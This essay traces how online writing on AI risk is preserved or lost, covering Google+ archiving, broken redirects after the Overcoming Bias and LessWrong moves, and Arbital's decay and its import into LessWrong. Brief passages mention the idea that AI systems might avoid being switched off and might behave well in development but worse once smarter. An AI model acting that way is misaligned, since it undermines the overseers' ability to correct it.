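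Archive Team saved 98.6% of Google+ profiles in under four weeks, with hundreds of volunteers running its software. The saved data took up 1.56 petabytes, about 4% of the Internet Archive's collection at the time. The Internet Archive's *Google Plus or Minus and the Ephemerality of Community* (2019) estimates that GeoCities at its peak was 10 to 15 terabytes, roughly a hundredth as much. The archive pays for storage from a limited budget, so it may not be able to keep every large site that closes.

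The 98.6% figure overstates how much conversation survives because it covers only profiles. Archive Team only partly saved the communities, where groups held discussions. Before the closure, Knight (2019), in *Google+ legacy to carry on postmortem thanks to the Internet Archive*, noted that the project could not save private or already deleted posts, and that long threads and full-size images were also at risk. Nobody seems to have listed the AI discussions on Google+, so there is no way to say how many the archive is missing.

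Some authors prepared for a platform's closure themselves. The computer scientist who blogs as 11011110 (2018) stopped posting to Google+ four months early and directed readers to a blog and a Mastodon account. The farewell post, *Goodbye, Google+!*, is now on a university server at Irvine. The post is not about AI risk, but the method would work for any author who started early enough.

Facebook has also hosted serious argument about AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that he needs to describe open problems in making advanced AI safe, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". In 2019 the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Anthony Zador used the site to debate instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would adopt some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. LeCun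 thought this would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a LessWrong user's copy of a Facebook exchange, made "for posterity". It lets people read the exchange without Facebook, but it isn't an exact transcript. The user improved the formatting, corrected typos and offered to make changes at the request of anyone quoted. This hardly matters for most purposes, but a historian who wanted to quote LeCun's precise words would still want the original or a second copy to compare. The French site Parlons Futur has a second copy.

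### Which authors get copied

croissanthology's worry about lesser-known authors is that this kind of rescue may pass them over. If readers are the ones who make the copies, later historians will inherit a sample weighted towards authors who were already popular. croissanthology compares the process to the copying of ancient texts by medieval monks, who favoured works relevant to Christianity. The people deciding what to copy could not know what scholars would want centuries later.

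A simple calculation gives the argument some force. If each of n readers independently has a chance q of saving a post, the chance of at least one copy is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose one reader in a thousand saves a copy of a post. A post with 5,000 readers has a 99% chance of being saved, and one with 100 readers has less than a 10% chance. But if those 100 readers are technical enthusiasts and one in a hundred saves what they read, the chance rises to 63%. These rates are invented, and a copy on a private disk is of little use to the public. Still, the example suggests that a small technical readership can give a post much of the protection a large one would, which fits Gwern's rescue of Bradbury's specialised paper.

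The Facebook cases fit the argument well. The debate among famous researchers has at least two public copies, and a later reviewer, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, called it "clearly historically important" despite not finding it very illuminating. The post that Alexander answered in 2014 survives only in his quotations. Writers can also become famous after they post. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* draws attention to a blog post that Legg wrote before co-founding DeepMind, in which he proposed backing several promising teams and dropping those that failed to progress, rather than relying on one centrally planned design. The person who shared it was impressed by how many of its ambitions Legg had since achieved, and quoted only part of it. An equally good proposal from somebody who never founded a company would have been less likely to be reread.

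Archive Team's *ArchiveBot/Futurology* provides a broader test. It lists 235 sites and pages about the future, transhumanism and AI, and marks 150 of them as saved by the group's crawling program. The program crawled the philosopher Nick Bostrom's site eight times between 2014 and 2021, which fits the argument. But the unsaved sites include the physicist Max Tegmark's MIT page, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's blog metamodern.com, and yudkowsky.net. The program did save several much smaller sites by David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, including abolitionist.com and wireheading.com.

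The crawl dates help explain this pattern. A large share of the crawls took place within a few weeks around the start of 2019, which suggests a few volunteers working through a list rather than thousands of readers saving their favourites. Fame helps a site get onto such a list, but saving it then depends on what the volunteers try and whether the crawl succeeds.

The list can understate or overstate how much has been preserved. It covers only this one program, so an "unsaved" site may have plenty of snapshots in the Wayback Machine from other sources. A "saved" site may have very little preserved. The only recorded crawl of heybryan.org, for example, collected 10 kibibytes, about enough for an error page or one short text. The status also doesn't show whether a site is still online, so the 85 should not be counted as losses.

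Google+ is a clearer exception to selection by popularity. Archive Team tried to copy every public profile, so an unknown user's posts had about the same chance of being saved as a celebrity's. Coverage varied instead by type of material, with communities and long threads preserved less completely than profiles. A mass rescue can save the work of people whom nobody would have chosen individually, but it needs a closing date, a volunteer group and somewhere to put the data, none of which a single blog has when it quietly expires.

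Community histories are also selective. In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, an entry for November 2008 relies on a Wayback Machine copy of a post from Overcoming Bias, a blog that has since changed address. The same timeline records that MIRI published an ebook of the blog's debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might surpass humans. Prominent exchanges thus exist in several forms, while a minor blogger's contribution to the same argument may exist only on its original page.

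The argument is hardest to test on the bloggers it most applies to, because a blog that nobody remembers will not appear on anyone's list. Even Accelerating Future, with its reported 100,000 monthly visitors, is missing from Archive Team's 235 entries. Whether a post is archived can depend on a single reader. Under croissanthology's own essay on archiving, a commenter expressed surprise at being the first person to submit it to the Wayback Machine.

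## How moving a site breaks its links

Bloggers who exported their posts from Typepad in time saved the text but not the links to it. The new platform gives each imported post an address in its own format, and links to the old addresses work only if somebody sets up redirects and keeps them running. The same problem arises when a site that is still running changes its software, so a forum can keep all its posts and still break thousands of links to them.

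### What has to move besides the text

Most outside links lead to posts, so the post addresses matter most. The usual way to redirect them is a table that pairs each old path with a new one. An example in the documentation for Discourse, a widely used forum program, redirects "forum/topic/123" to "t/welcome-to-our-community/456". Each entry matches one old path exactly, so a forum with 50,000 topics needs 50,000 entries. If the new software keeps the old numbers or titles, a single rule can replace the table. Otherwise, whoever runs the import has to store each post's old number beside its new one, because the match is hard to reconstruct later.

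The operator of Quaddicted, a site about the computer game Quake, had no table matching old addresses to new ones after moving its forum to Discourse. Every old forum address now redirects to the new forum's front page, so a reader following an old link gets a soft 404. According to the notice *Old forum URLs now redirect to these new forums*, all the posts can still be found by searching. The operator had no time to match the addresses and offered a copy of the old forum to any volunteer who would. Keeping a static copy at the old addresses hadn't worked either, because they contained question marks and the web server had no reasonable way to serve files with such names.

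Links to single comments are harder to keep working. Many end in an anchor, the part of an address after a "#", which marks a place on the page. The browser doesn't send the anchor to the server, so the server can redirect the post but can't look up the comment. The browser then looks for the old anchor on the new page and shows the top of the page if it isn't there. In *Remapping old imported forum permalinks to posts and topics*, one administrator settled for cutting the comment part off old links so that they would open the whole topic. A link checker will report these links as working, but a reader may never find the comment in a long topic.

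Posts also link to the author's earlier posts, and after an import those links still contain the old addresses. Redirects don't always cover them. In *Redirecting internal links via routes*, a Discourse user describes a redirect that worked when the old address was typed into the browser but not when the link was clicked inside a post. The advice was to rewrite the links in the posts. If nobody does that after a change of domain, links between the site's posts break when the old domain lapses.

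A page can also display an address on its hosting company's domain. Yudkowsky's *Overcoming Bias* (copyright 2008, though the text runs to May 2009) is a page on yudkowsky.net, but the address shown at its foot is on wpengine.com, a hosting company's domain. If someone cites that address and Yudkowsky later changes hosts, he may be unable to redirect the link.

Images have to move separately from posts, as on Typepad, and Gwern finds that they often break in migrations, so a post's images still need checking even when the redirect leads to the right post. A site-wide redirect between the HTTP and HTTPS versions of an address can also make a browser block an image or script for security reasons.

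Even a careful move can cause small losses that are easy to miss. *Blog move has landed* (2008) describes a move from Blogger to WordPress in which the author imported every post and set up redirects for all of them. But the author couldn't redirect the RSS feed, the file that subscribers' software checks for new posts, and the import dropped commenters' email and web addresses. A web address may be the only clue to who wrote a comment signed with a common first name.

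Authors can protect their byline and the publication date by putting both in the text. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, now has older posts on Substack. One of them, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), gives Bergal's name and the full date in its opening line, so a reader can find both even if a later platform attaches a different byline.

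### Redirects that lead to other redirects

Each reorganisation can add another redirect between an old link and its page. Gwern imagines a reader who linked to a PDF on gwern.net in 2015 and left the last letter off ".pdf". By Gwern's count, that link would now pass through five redirects.

| Redirect | What changes | Path afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insecure HTTP becomes secure HTTPS | docs/2010-anderson.pd |
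| 2 | "www" disappears from the domain | docs/2010-anderson.pd |
| 3 | The folder "docs" becomes "doc" | doc/2010-anderson.pd |
| 4 | The file name regains its missing letter | doc/2010-anderson.pdf |
| 5 | The file moves to a subject folder | doc/statistics/prediction/2010-anderson.pdf |

Gwern expects a sixth redirect, because the prediction folder is too full and the paper will probably move to a subfolder. Six redirects would take 0.3 seconds at an optimistic 50 milliseconds each.

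The delay matters much less than the risk of failure. Gwern's redirects are all on one site with one attentive owner, but a chain across several owners' sites fails as soon as any of them drops a redirect. If each redirect had an independent 98% chance of lasting another year, a chain of five would have a 0.98^5 ≈ 90% chance. An operator can shorten a chain by pointing every old rule directly to the final address, but has to do so again after each move.

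The forum for Arduino, a brand of small programmable circuit boards, changed its address format twice. In *Sniffing for an old post*, a user looks up an original address in the Wayback Machine and finds a snapshot of the redirect from the first change. The redirect leads to an address that now returns a 404 because of the second change. The second change kept the topic numbers, however.

Gwern treats redirects as links about to break and replaces them with their final addresses. A redirect is evidence that someone has changed a site, and the next change may break the redirect. Operators often keep redirects working for a while after they change domains or switch to HTTPS and then break them, perhaps because they think readers have had time to update their links.

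Having two addresses for one page also makes repairs harder. A web archive may hold the page under only one of them. Someone who searches a site for broken links to one address will miss those to the other, and readers may copy the outdated address into new comments.

This argument comes from long experience with one heavily linked site. Nobody seems to have tracked working redirects for years to see whether they fail sooner than direct links. The many failed redirects that Garg and colleagues found are consistent with Gwern's view, but it is unclear from their crawl how many of those redirects ever worked.

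Repairing the links takes little work, at least for a site stored as text files. A script collects the outside links, requests each one and records the address where the request ends. Gwern checks each pair of old and new addresses by eye to remove bad destinations, and the script then replaces the old addresses across the site. The check matters because a new address may lead to a home page, or stop working before any archive has saved it. Gwern can still find the old address in the version history of the site's files.

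Short links carry the same risk, but a third party controls the redirect. Google's goo.gl service replaced a long address with a short code and kept the destination in Google's database. Google stopped accepting new links in 2019 and announced in July 2024 that the existing ones would stop working on 25 August 2025. Shortly before that date, it limited the shutdown to links with no activity in late 2024.

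The exemption favours links that people still click. A short link in a blog post may have had no visitors in those months, yet it could be the only record of what the author was citing. A broken blog address often contains a date and part of a title that a reader can search for, but a goo.gl code reveals nothing about the destination.

### Two moves at Overcoming Bias

Overcoming Bias has been through both a partial move and a complete one. According to its *About* page, the blog had a few dozen authors in all. Yudkowsky blogged there daily from August 2007 and drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. In 2009 he moved his old posts to LessWrong with "URL forwarding" and told readers not to worry about links to the old domain.

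*They love coding too much*, a post on the blog Midas Oracle, said that Hanson was expelling people from Overcoming Bias. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had asked to move his posts and that nobody else had asked to. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued with each other on one blog, and the move put their posts on separate sites. Hanson also said that LessWrong's programmers had written the code for his new site, so Overcoming Bias was changing its software too.

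In 2011, the LessWrong user Alexandros posted *96 Bad Links in the Sequences*, which reported how well the forwarding worked. A scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages, went through 702 of Yudkowsky's posts, totaling 917,854 words. They included everything up to *Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories* except threads of quotations. This set is broader than the Sequences proper, since LessWrong says Yudkowsky arranged only about half of the original essays into series.

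The scraper checked only links to overcomingbias.com and flagged 96 as faulty. Some returned a 404. Others had once led to a particular comment but now opened only the article, or landed partway down the page for no obvious reason. Alexandros later found that four of the flagged links pointed to entire comment sections and worked properly, which left 92. He blamed the move and a later reorganisation of Overcoming Bias.

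Anyone with editing rights could repair some of the links. Repairing the links to comments required Yudkowsky or somebody else who knew which comments he had meant. Alexandros suggested instead opening the old page in the Wayback Machine to see which comment a link led to, then finding that comment on LessWrong and copying its new address. He was willing to automate this if somebody would apply the corrections. One reader supplied the right address for a single comment, and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute invited him to email further fixes, but it is unclear from these replies whether anyone repaired the rest.

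Some links may have pointed to comments that no longer existed. A commenter suspected that the missing comments included some by Roko, once a leading contributor, who had deleted all of his posts and comments. Another reader found the broken comment links especially annoying where Yudkowsky's argument depended on the linked comment.

The 92 broken links are a minimum, because Alexandros didn't check links to other sites and his scraper couldn't find links from other people's pages to the old blog. He also didn't report how many links to overcomingbias.com the posts contained, so the figure doesn't give a failure rate. Other links still worked but sent readers from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias and back, and would break if Hanson's site dropped its redirects.

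Alexandros kept the LessWrong post short by putting the list of faulty links on PiratePad, a free site for shared documents. The post gives the total, but finding out which links were broken depends on a third website.

Some of the moved posts also refer to parts of the old site that did not move with them. *Misc Meta*, now on LessWrong, still directs readers to a Welcome page on the Overcoming Bias sidebar and a bookmarking tool below "Recent Posts".

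That list became more useful after the second move. In early 2023, Hanson moved the blog to Substack. Gwern complained in the comments that the change had removed the tags, the monthly and yearly archives, the recent comments sidebar and the lists of posts by each author. On a blog with dozens of past authors, those lists had been the obvious way to find everything by Bostrom or Finney. Gwern couldn't say what else was missing, because the old site was no longer there to compare.

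Hanson kept the domain, so old links still reach a server he chose, but the paths changed. A post once at "2010/03/hard-facts-med.html" is now at "p/hard-facts-medhtml", which keeps the old file ending without its dot. One rule could convert most old paths to new ones, but not the reverse, because the new path doesn't include the year or month. A reader with only the new address would need to work out the old one to find snapshots from before the move.

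Old comment links also include a number assigned by the previous software. They can open the right comment only if the import kept both the comment and its number. After the move, one reader asked Hanson about the comments, particularly those on his debate with Yudkowsky about AI, but there is no answer in the thread.

The move may also have left a false gap in at least one outside record. The *Overcoming Bias* entry on ooh.directory shows an average of about ten posts a month in 2022, none from February to May 2023, and four in June. Hanson could have stopped writing for four months, but given the timing, it is more likely that the directory stopped receiving the feed.

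Hanson had reasons to accept some of this. Commenters expected Substack to bring him more readers, and several cited the economist Bryan Caplan, who had reported gaining readers after his own move. Gwern answered that Hanson could have crossposted to Substack and left the old site alone.

### LessWrong's change of software

By 2017 LessWrong felt abandoned to its regular users, and its software was so old that Trike, the company maintaining it, struggled to install security updates. A new team built a replacement at lesserwrong.com, a domain registered on 30 May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki. They imported the old site's content. That September they opened the new site for public testing, as *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* announced.

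In 2018, long-standing users voted on whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. The likely alternative was a static copy of the old site, which would have kept the Sequences online with little maintenance. One voter objected that authors would no longer be able to edit their posts at the original addresses. The announcement, *Leaving beta voting on moving to LessWrong.com*, promised that a move would not break old links to the site.

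A team member said in the comments that they had been watching the old site's traffic statistics to make sure they covered all the incoming links. This is a good way to find addresses that people use, but it could miss a link in an obscure paper that nobody followed during that period. Google's activity test for goo.gl would remove the same kind of link.

Old LessWrong addresses begin with "/lw/" and a short code, while new ones begin with "/posts/" and a 17-character code. There is no simple way to calculate one code from the other, so the redirects need a record that links the two. The redirects still work for the 2011 post on bad links, which opens even from an old comment address in Alexandros's thread. The old format put a comment's code in the path, which the server receives and can use to redirect the reader. This would have been much harder if the code had been in an anchor, which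 browsers don't send to the server.

The import missed some material. A user noticed during the vote that the questions and results of old polls had disappeared. Someone else proposed redirecting readers to the Wayback Machine if the team couldn't maintain an archive of the old site. The first user warned that the snapshots there might lack later comments, or comments in long threads that appeared only when a reader clicked "load more comments".

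The temporary domain created another set of links to maintain. People had linked to lesserwrong.com for months, including in the discussion of the vote. In the last step of the move, described in *Alert running final migration possible downtime*, the team redirected all those addresses to lesswrong.com, so somebody has to keep renewing a domain the site no longer uses.

Later rebuilds have to preserve these redirects too. *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* describes the EA Forum's move to LessWrong's new code, including a plan to transfer posts and accounts and redirect old links "as needed". LessWrong has since converted its code to a different framework with the help of very large AI-generated changes. *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* describes that conversion. The EA Forum team chose instead to write new code and switch over one page at a time. This makes broken pages easier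 to catch, but a rule for addresses from 2009 is easy to overlook because nothing on the current site uses them.

### Medium, Substack and custom domains

As with typepad.com, authors who leave medium.com or substack.com can't redirect their old addresses. Usually they can only leave the old posts online with a note about the new site. An author with a custom domain can redirect each old path if the new host allows it.

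Medium has changed its policy on custom domains more than once. *Medium Deprecates Custom Domains* (2018), a post on Tsai's blog, quotes a notice that Medium would offer no new ones, but that existing ones would work "for the foreseeable future". The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson advised against starting a publication there without the "escape hatch" of a custom domain. Medium later brought the feature back, and members no longer had to pay the previous $75 charge per domain, according to Dignited's *Custom Domains are Back on Medium*.

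Using a custom domain on Medium still requires a paid membership, according to *How to connect a custom domain to Medium*, a guide from the domain seller NameSilo. When an author adds a domain, Medium automatically redirects the old medium.com addresses to it. Adopting a custom domain partway through a blog's life is therefore fairly safe, although Medium still controls the redirects.

Disconnecting a domain needs more care. *How to remove a custom domain*, from the newsletter host beehiiv, warns that all existing links to the domain stop working once the author removes it, and can work again only if the author connects the domain to a new site and recreates the paths. An author who removes a domain from the host but leaves its Domain Name System entry unchanged may also lose control of what readers see. On Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, another user might then be able to attach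 the domain to their own project, according to a 2024 request titled *add warning about removing CNAME record from DNS after removing a domain*.

Medium and Substack both let authors export their writing. Medium supplies posts as HTML files, and Substack adds a spreadsheet of posts and the list of subscribers. As with Typepad, authors have to save the images separately, and the exports have generally left out other people's comments.

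LessWrong's entry for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* gives a medium.com address as the original source, but Christiano later used his own domain, ai-alignment.com, for this Medium blog on AI alignment. The older link therefore works only as long as Medium keeps its redirect and Christiano keeps his domain.

Christiano also republished many of these posts on the Alignment Forum, so their text no longer depends on Medium, but a crosspost doesn't repair links to the original. Links within the copy could still lead to Medium, and the copy would lack the original's comments.

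Scott Alexander avoided most of these problems when he began Astral Codex Ten on Substack in 2021. He left Slate Star Codex where it was, so its posts and comments kept their addresses. The neuroscience blogger at xcorr.net did the same after 15 years on WordPress.com, and promised in *Migrating to Substack* (2025) that the archives would stay there. But a blogger who does this has to keep paying for and maintaining a site that gets no new posts.

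## Arbital and other wikis that closed or were absorbed

Arbital stayed online for about seven years after its founder stopped developing it. It held some of the most detailed early writing on AI alignment, including roughly 250,000 words by Yudkowsky. In February 2025 the LessWrong team copied Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki.

Wikis are harder to preserve than blogs. Most blog posts make sense on their own, but a wiki page relies on linked pages for many definitions, so a copy can be hard to follow without them. Several people may also rewrite a page over the years, so a copy can be hard to cite without a record of who wrote which version.

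### How Arbital began and ended

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to the programmer Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found "a huge graveyard" of them and said no. In January 2015, after failing to think of a better start-up, he changed his mind. In *Arbital postmortem* (2018), Andreev recalls thinking that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code.

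Arbital's team wanted to improve on Wikipedia. Each page would explain a single concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course suited to what a reader already knew. The team planned to add tools for debate, notifications and ratings later. Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page description of the project in 2015, but Andreev admits that for a while the team had no good short explanation of it, which made it hard to interest anyone else.

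Arbital's team mainly wanted to explain AI safety. They expected that a site full of AI safety pages, mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance, so in 2016 they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April. Many people liked the idea of reading such explanations, but very few would write them. One invited writer later explained that answering questions on a mathematics forum brought quick thanks, while an Arbital page might depend on other people's pages that the writer hadn't checked.

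At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of the readers came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. A copy of that guide, *Bayes' Theorem*, is now on gwern.net. It still opens with a notice that some of its interactive programs no longer work and that people should read the Arbital version instead, though Arbital later decayed too.

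In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team decided to stop waiting for his instructions. He was the only person using the software seriously, but he wasn't in the office every day, and the team often couldn't proceed without him.

They also gave up on explanations and began building a discussion site around "claims". A claim was a page with one statement, which readers could rate by probability or by how far they agreed. Bloggers could use the same claim in several posts, and everyone could see how readers had rated it.

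Andreev burned out in early 2017 and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that almost everyone wanted better online debate but almost nobody would work for it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep to the existing plan, and left when he didn't. Andreev carried on alone with Arbital 2.0, a blogging network aimed first at mathematicians, until he burned out again and gave up at the end of the year. By 31 January 2018 he had published the postmortem and was closing the company. Its software and intellectual property were due to go to MIRI.

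### Why the writing stayed on an unmaintained site

Yudkowsky kept writing on Arbital while the company struggled. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev wrote that the platform was "pretty certain" to stay because Yudkowsky relied so heavily on its special features, and that MIRI would probably adopt it if the venture failed. The site did stay online, but MIRI took over a large, complicated program without the team that had written it. Andreev already considered the technology "somewhat obsolete" and the code full of unnecessary features.

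Arbital's features also made its writing hard to move. Under its "requisites" system, for example, an author could mark which concepts a page taught and which ones a reader needed first, and the site used this information to suggest what to read next. The team spent a long time adjusting the system on a set of about 30 pages. A blog could have stored the text of those pages but not the connections. Other features, such as the question-and-answer system, were hardly used. Anyone moving the pages would first have to work out which features the text depended on.

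LessWrong was also neglected before Oliver Habryka decided to rebuild it. He writes in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped maintaining it around 2012. Nobody took over Arbital from Andreev in the same way, even though its main subject was becoming more respectable. By 2018, Andreev thought that AI safety no longer needed the cover of mathematics, and that if he ever returned to the work he would build the project he had started with, an explanation site for Yudkowsky and other AI safety writers.

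Arbital's team once hoped that LessWrong's readers would move to Arbital. *Arbital as single conversational locus*, a 2016 page by alexei (Andreev's username) and Eric B, argued that LessWrong's decline had left its community with no common place for discussion, and that Arbital could become one. The page is now part of LessWrong.

### Decay and the volunteer copies

Arbital was slow even while people were working on it. In 2017 Andreev warned a would-be contributor that the full list of mathematics pages would take a long time to load. By 2019 the LessWrong user emmab found the whole site "unusably slow" and hard to search, and made a copy. Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, had asked for the data about a year earlier and been told it was too difficult.

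emmab's program downloaded the data behind each page as JSON, a text format for structured data, and then built plain web pages from the saved files. This made it possible to improve the presentation without going back to Arbital's struggling server. emmab disabled the download step before releasing the program, and asked people not to fetch all the pages again without good reason.

In the first version, mathematical notation and links between pages didn't work properly, and some pages were missing. One missing page was a long dialogue about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that assumes unlimited computing power. The program may have missed it because its address differed from that of the main page on the subject only by a short code at the end. The second version, available by 28 June 2019, included the dialogue and fixed the notation and links.

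The copied data includes metadata as well as the text of the pages. For Arbital's page about itself, it includes the original address, the edit number (33) and the usernames of the 25 people who had liked the page. emmab put copies on two file-sharing services and on GitHub, and another volunteer set up a mirror at obormot.net.

The index of the Arbital mirror includes notes from Yudkowsky's "office hours" in April 2016, his list of the features he most wanted, and a page for testing the editor. These pages say little of use about alignment, but they are useful for the history of the site. When a reader asked in 2017 for an account of Arbital's development, Andreev answered that none existed apart from a blog that covered a fraction of it.

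A plain copy of Arbital can't reproduce all of its features. In the mirror's index, the description of one post about consciousness research is just three codes where Arbital would have shown claims for readers to rate. On the mirrored *Bayes' rule* page, an editor's note appears in the text with the code still around it. In the note, the editor sets out a calculation and asks others to leave it there "so the above paragraph is not edited to be wrong".

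GreaterWrong, a faster site for browsing LessWrong and the EA Forum, also has a viewer for Arbital. Commenters were still recommending it in 2025 because it didn't have the original's loading problems. One person replied that it was a good source for links but lacked a large fraction of Arbital's features, including a way to choose between different treatments of the same subject.

The original site kept getting worse. Gwern's *Proposal*, a page on combining forums with wikis, quotes a 2024 comment in which Habryka described Arbital as "going through another round of slowly rotting away". Its search was broken, and restrictions imposed by Google's hosting service made it very hard to repair. By early 2025, pages loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could open a new account or log in to an old one, so contributors could no longer correct their own pages.

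### What the 2025 import moved and changed

The LessWrong team decided not to keep Arbital running. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby explain that they worked with MIRI to move its public pages and a "decent chunk" of its features to LessWrong. They redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages to make this possible and released the new design a few weeks early to find bugs.

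| Arbital feature | What it does | Status on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Offer several treatments of one subject as tabs | Rebuilt, and users can add new ones |
| Summaries | Control the preview that appears over a link | Rebuilt, with more than one allowed per page |
| Claims | Let readers rate a statement | Rebuilt, reviving an earlier LessWrong feature |
| Likes | Show which named users approve of a page | Rebuilt, and used to rank pages |
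| Red links | Mark concepts that still need a page | Rebuilt |
| Guides and paths | Lead a reader through pages in order | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Prerequisites | Mark what a reader should know first | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Page speeds | Point to faster or slower explanations | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Relationships | Connect pages on related subjects | Read-only, on imported pages |

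The read-only features still work, in a limited form, on pages that had them before the move, but authors can't add them to new pages. An old course on probability can keep its reading order, for example, but nobody can use the same tools to build one on a newer subject. The imported *Bayes' rule* page still credits "Arbital's technology" and includes instructions for changing pages with the "Say what?" and "Go faster" buttons.

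The lenses were probably the most important feature to rebuild, because some of Arbital's best explanations were alternatives to a main page. LessWrong's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, for example, is for people who are good at mathematics and want to get straight to the point. Its opening matches the wording of the GreaterWrong copy, except that a joke about an invented disease, "Diseasitis", has moved from a note to a numbered footnote.

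The team moved only public content. Arbital had also offered private areas, each with its own address. Arbital's team launched a private test version for MIRI at the end of 2015, but it was many months before MIRI staff other than Yudkowsky slowly began using it. The import would have missed any private pages left on Arbital. Their authors couldn't retrieve them once logins stopped working, so recovering them would depend on whoever held the database.

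It isn't clear whether old links to arbital.com now lead to the new pages. In the announcement, the team promised redirects once Yudkowsky had approved the result, "hopefully within a few weeks", but it doesn't seem to have confirmed publicly that they work. One hint that they might is that the word "Arbital" links to arbital.lesswrong.com in Gwern's copy of Habryka's comment. Gwern's link-repair script may have followed a redirect from arbital.com, but Habryka could also have used the LessWrong address in the first place.

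A complete set of redirects would have to cover the lenses as well as the main pages. The address of the Solomonoff dialogue identified it with a code after a question mark. Browsers send that part of an address to the server, unlike an anchor, so a redirect could use the code to open the right lens. A simpler redirect that ignored the code would take readers to the main page on Solomonoff induction, where they would have to find the dialogue themselves.

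### Readers gained and context lost

The import almost certainly brought the pages more readers, though no public traffic figures show how many. LessWrong's old wiki was still getting about two thousand page views a day in 2020, at least ten times the number of daily readers Andreev remembered for Arbital. One reader can account for many page views, but the gap is large.

The LessWrong team also worked to attract readers. They picked about twenty of the Arbital pages they found most engaging, put them in order and paid test readers to review the choices. Ruby and RobertM presented the selection in a second post, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The two posts received about 280 and 210 points in LessWrong's weighted voting, which suggests considerable interest but doesn't show how many people read the articles.

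The LessWrong team created the new reading order, which helps newcomers. Yudkowsky wrote the articles as wiki pages with no set order, and neither he nor MIRI endorsed the selection. The team also wrote some new descriptions. Arbital introduced "context disaster" with the warning that some designs cause an AI to behave nicely during development and much less nicely once it is smarter. In the LessWrong list, the team explains that people would now call this "misgeneralization", meaning that good behaviour learned in one setting fails to carry over to another. Present-day readers will understand the new description more quickly, but anyone studying how the idea developed needs to know that Arbital's introduction didn't use the word "misgeneralization".

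For Arbital's last few years, nobody could edit a page because nobody could log in. On LessWrong, anyone with an account can propose improvements, and the team particularly wants help with unfinished pages. The team sets a much higher bar for changes to the best imported pages, especially those written in one author's voice. This gives Yudkowsky's articles some protection, but only if moderators notice and reverse bad edits.

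According to a reply in the comments on the announcement, when someone rewrites another person's wiki page, the previous author usually objects and tries to reverse the changes. With lenses, a person who disagrees can instead write a separate version and leave the original alone. If readers prefer the new version, it can move ahead of the old one.

Gwern doubts that wikis with several versions of each page can succeed, and cites Arbital as an example. Gwern argues that most wikis have few editors, that parallel versions spread those editors even more thinly, and that authors soon abandon their own versions. This objection applies more to new writing than to preservation, because a finished article from 2016 can survive without many editors. But a shortage of editors does make it less likely that other people will update the imported pages.

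LessWrong's Concepts page now orders subjects by votes, ranking each by its most popular lens. A main page with a score of 30 appears above a rival with 40 if one of its lenses has 50. Each like counts for as much as that user's strong vote, so established members have more influence than newcomers. A page that was important in 2016 may appear far down the list if its subject is no longer popular.

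Some early complaints were about how LessWrong handles wiki pages. One reader wanted to dispute part of an article about instrumental goals, but clicking the comment button hid the article and showed an invitation to propose changes to the page. A reply agreed that the wording should change. Another reader asked for a list of the articles each person had worked on, but there wasn't one, because user profiles listed every edit separately. The obormot.net mirror still has an index by editor, so it is easier to find everything by Nate Soares there, for example.

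Not everybody thinks the lost features matter. A commenter on the 2019 copy guessed that Arbital's special tools had never made the writing more than about 30% more valuable than it would have been in an ordinary format. Many people loved the guide to Bayes' rule, but Andreev couldn't tell how much of that was due to the format and how much to Yudkowsky's writing. If the value came mostly from the writing, the import has kept most of it. The mirrors are still worth keeping as a record of how Arbital's pages looked in 2019, before anyone at LessWrong could edit them.

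### Other wikis and a forum

LessWrong used to have a separate wiki that ran on MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia uses. In September 2020 the team began moving it into the main site. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 573 pages. Of these, 76 became new tags, which users can attach to posts, and 111 covered the same concept as an existing tag. The other 386, about two thirds, became ordinary wiki pages, often because the subject was too minor for a tag or too similar to another tag. These include the entry that directs readers to archived copies of Steven Kaas's lost blog.

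The 111 overlapping pages took the most work. A program added each old page's revision history to the history of the matching tag, and then a person had to combine the two texts. Until somebody did, readers saw only the tag's text and had to search the history for the rest. One reader complained that a discussion of manipulative technology had disappeared from view this way. Another noticed that the page on "adversarial process" was missing, and the team member who had sorted the roughly 600 pages agreed that it should have been included.

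Volunteers helped with the merging, and the team declared the import complete in *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* after dozens of hours of manual cleanup. The revision history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Wiki/Tagging* page suggests that this happened by 24 November 2020. The team planned to switch the old wiki off eventually. When a volunteer asked whether its addresses would redirect to the new pages, the reply dealt with their other questions but not that one.

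Other sites still cite the old wiki. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, for instance, cites the October 2017 version of "History of Less Wrong". That page is among the 386, so LessWrong has a version of it, but readers would need its revision history to see the 2017 text.

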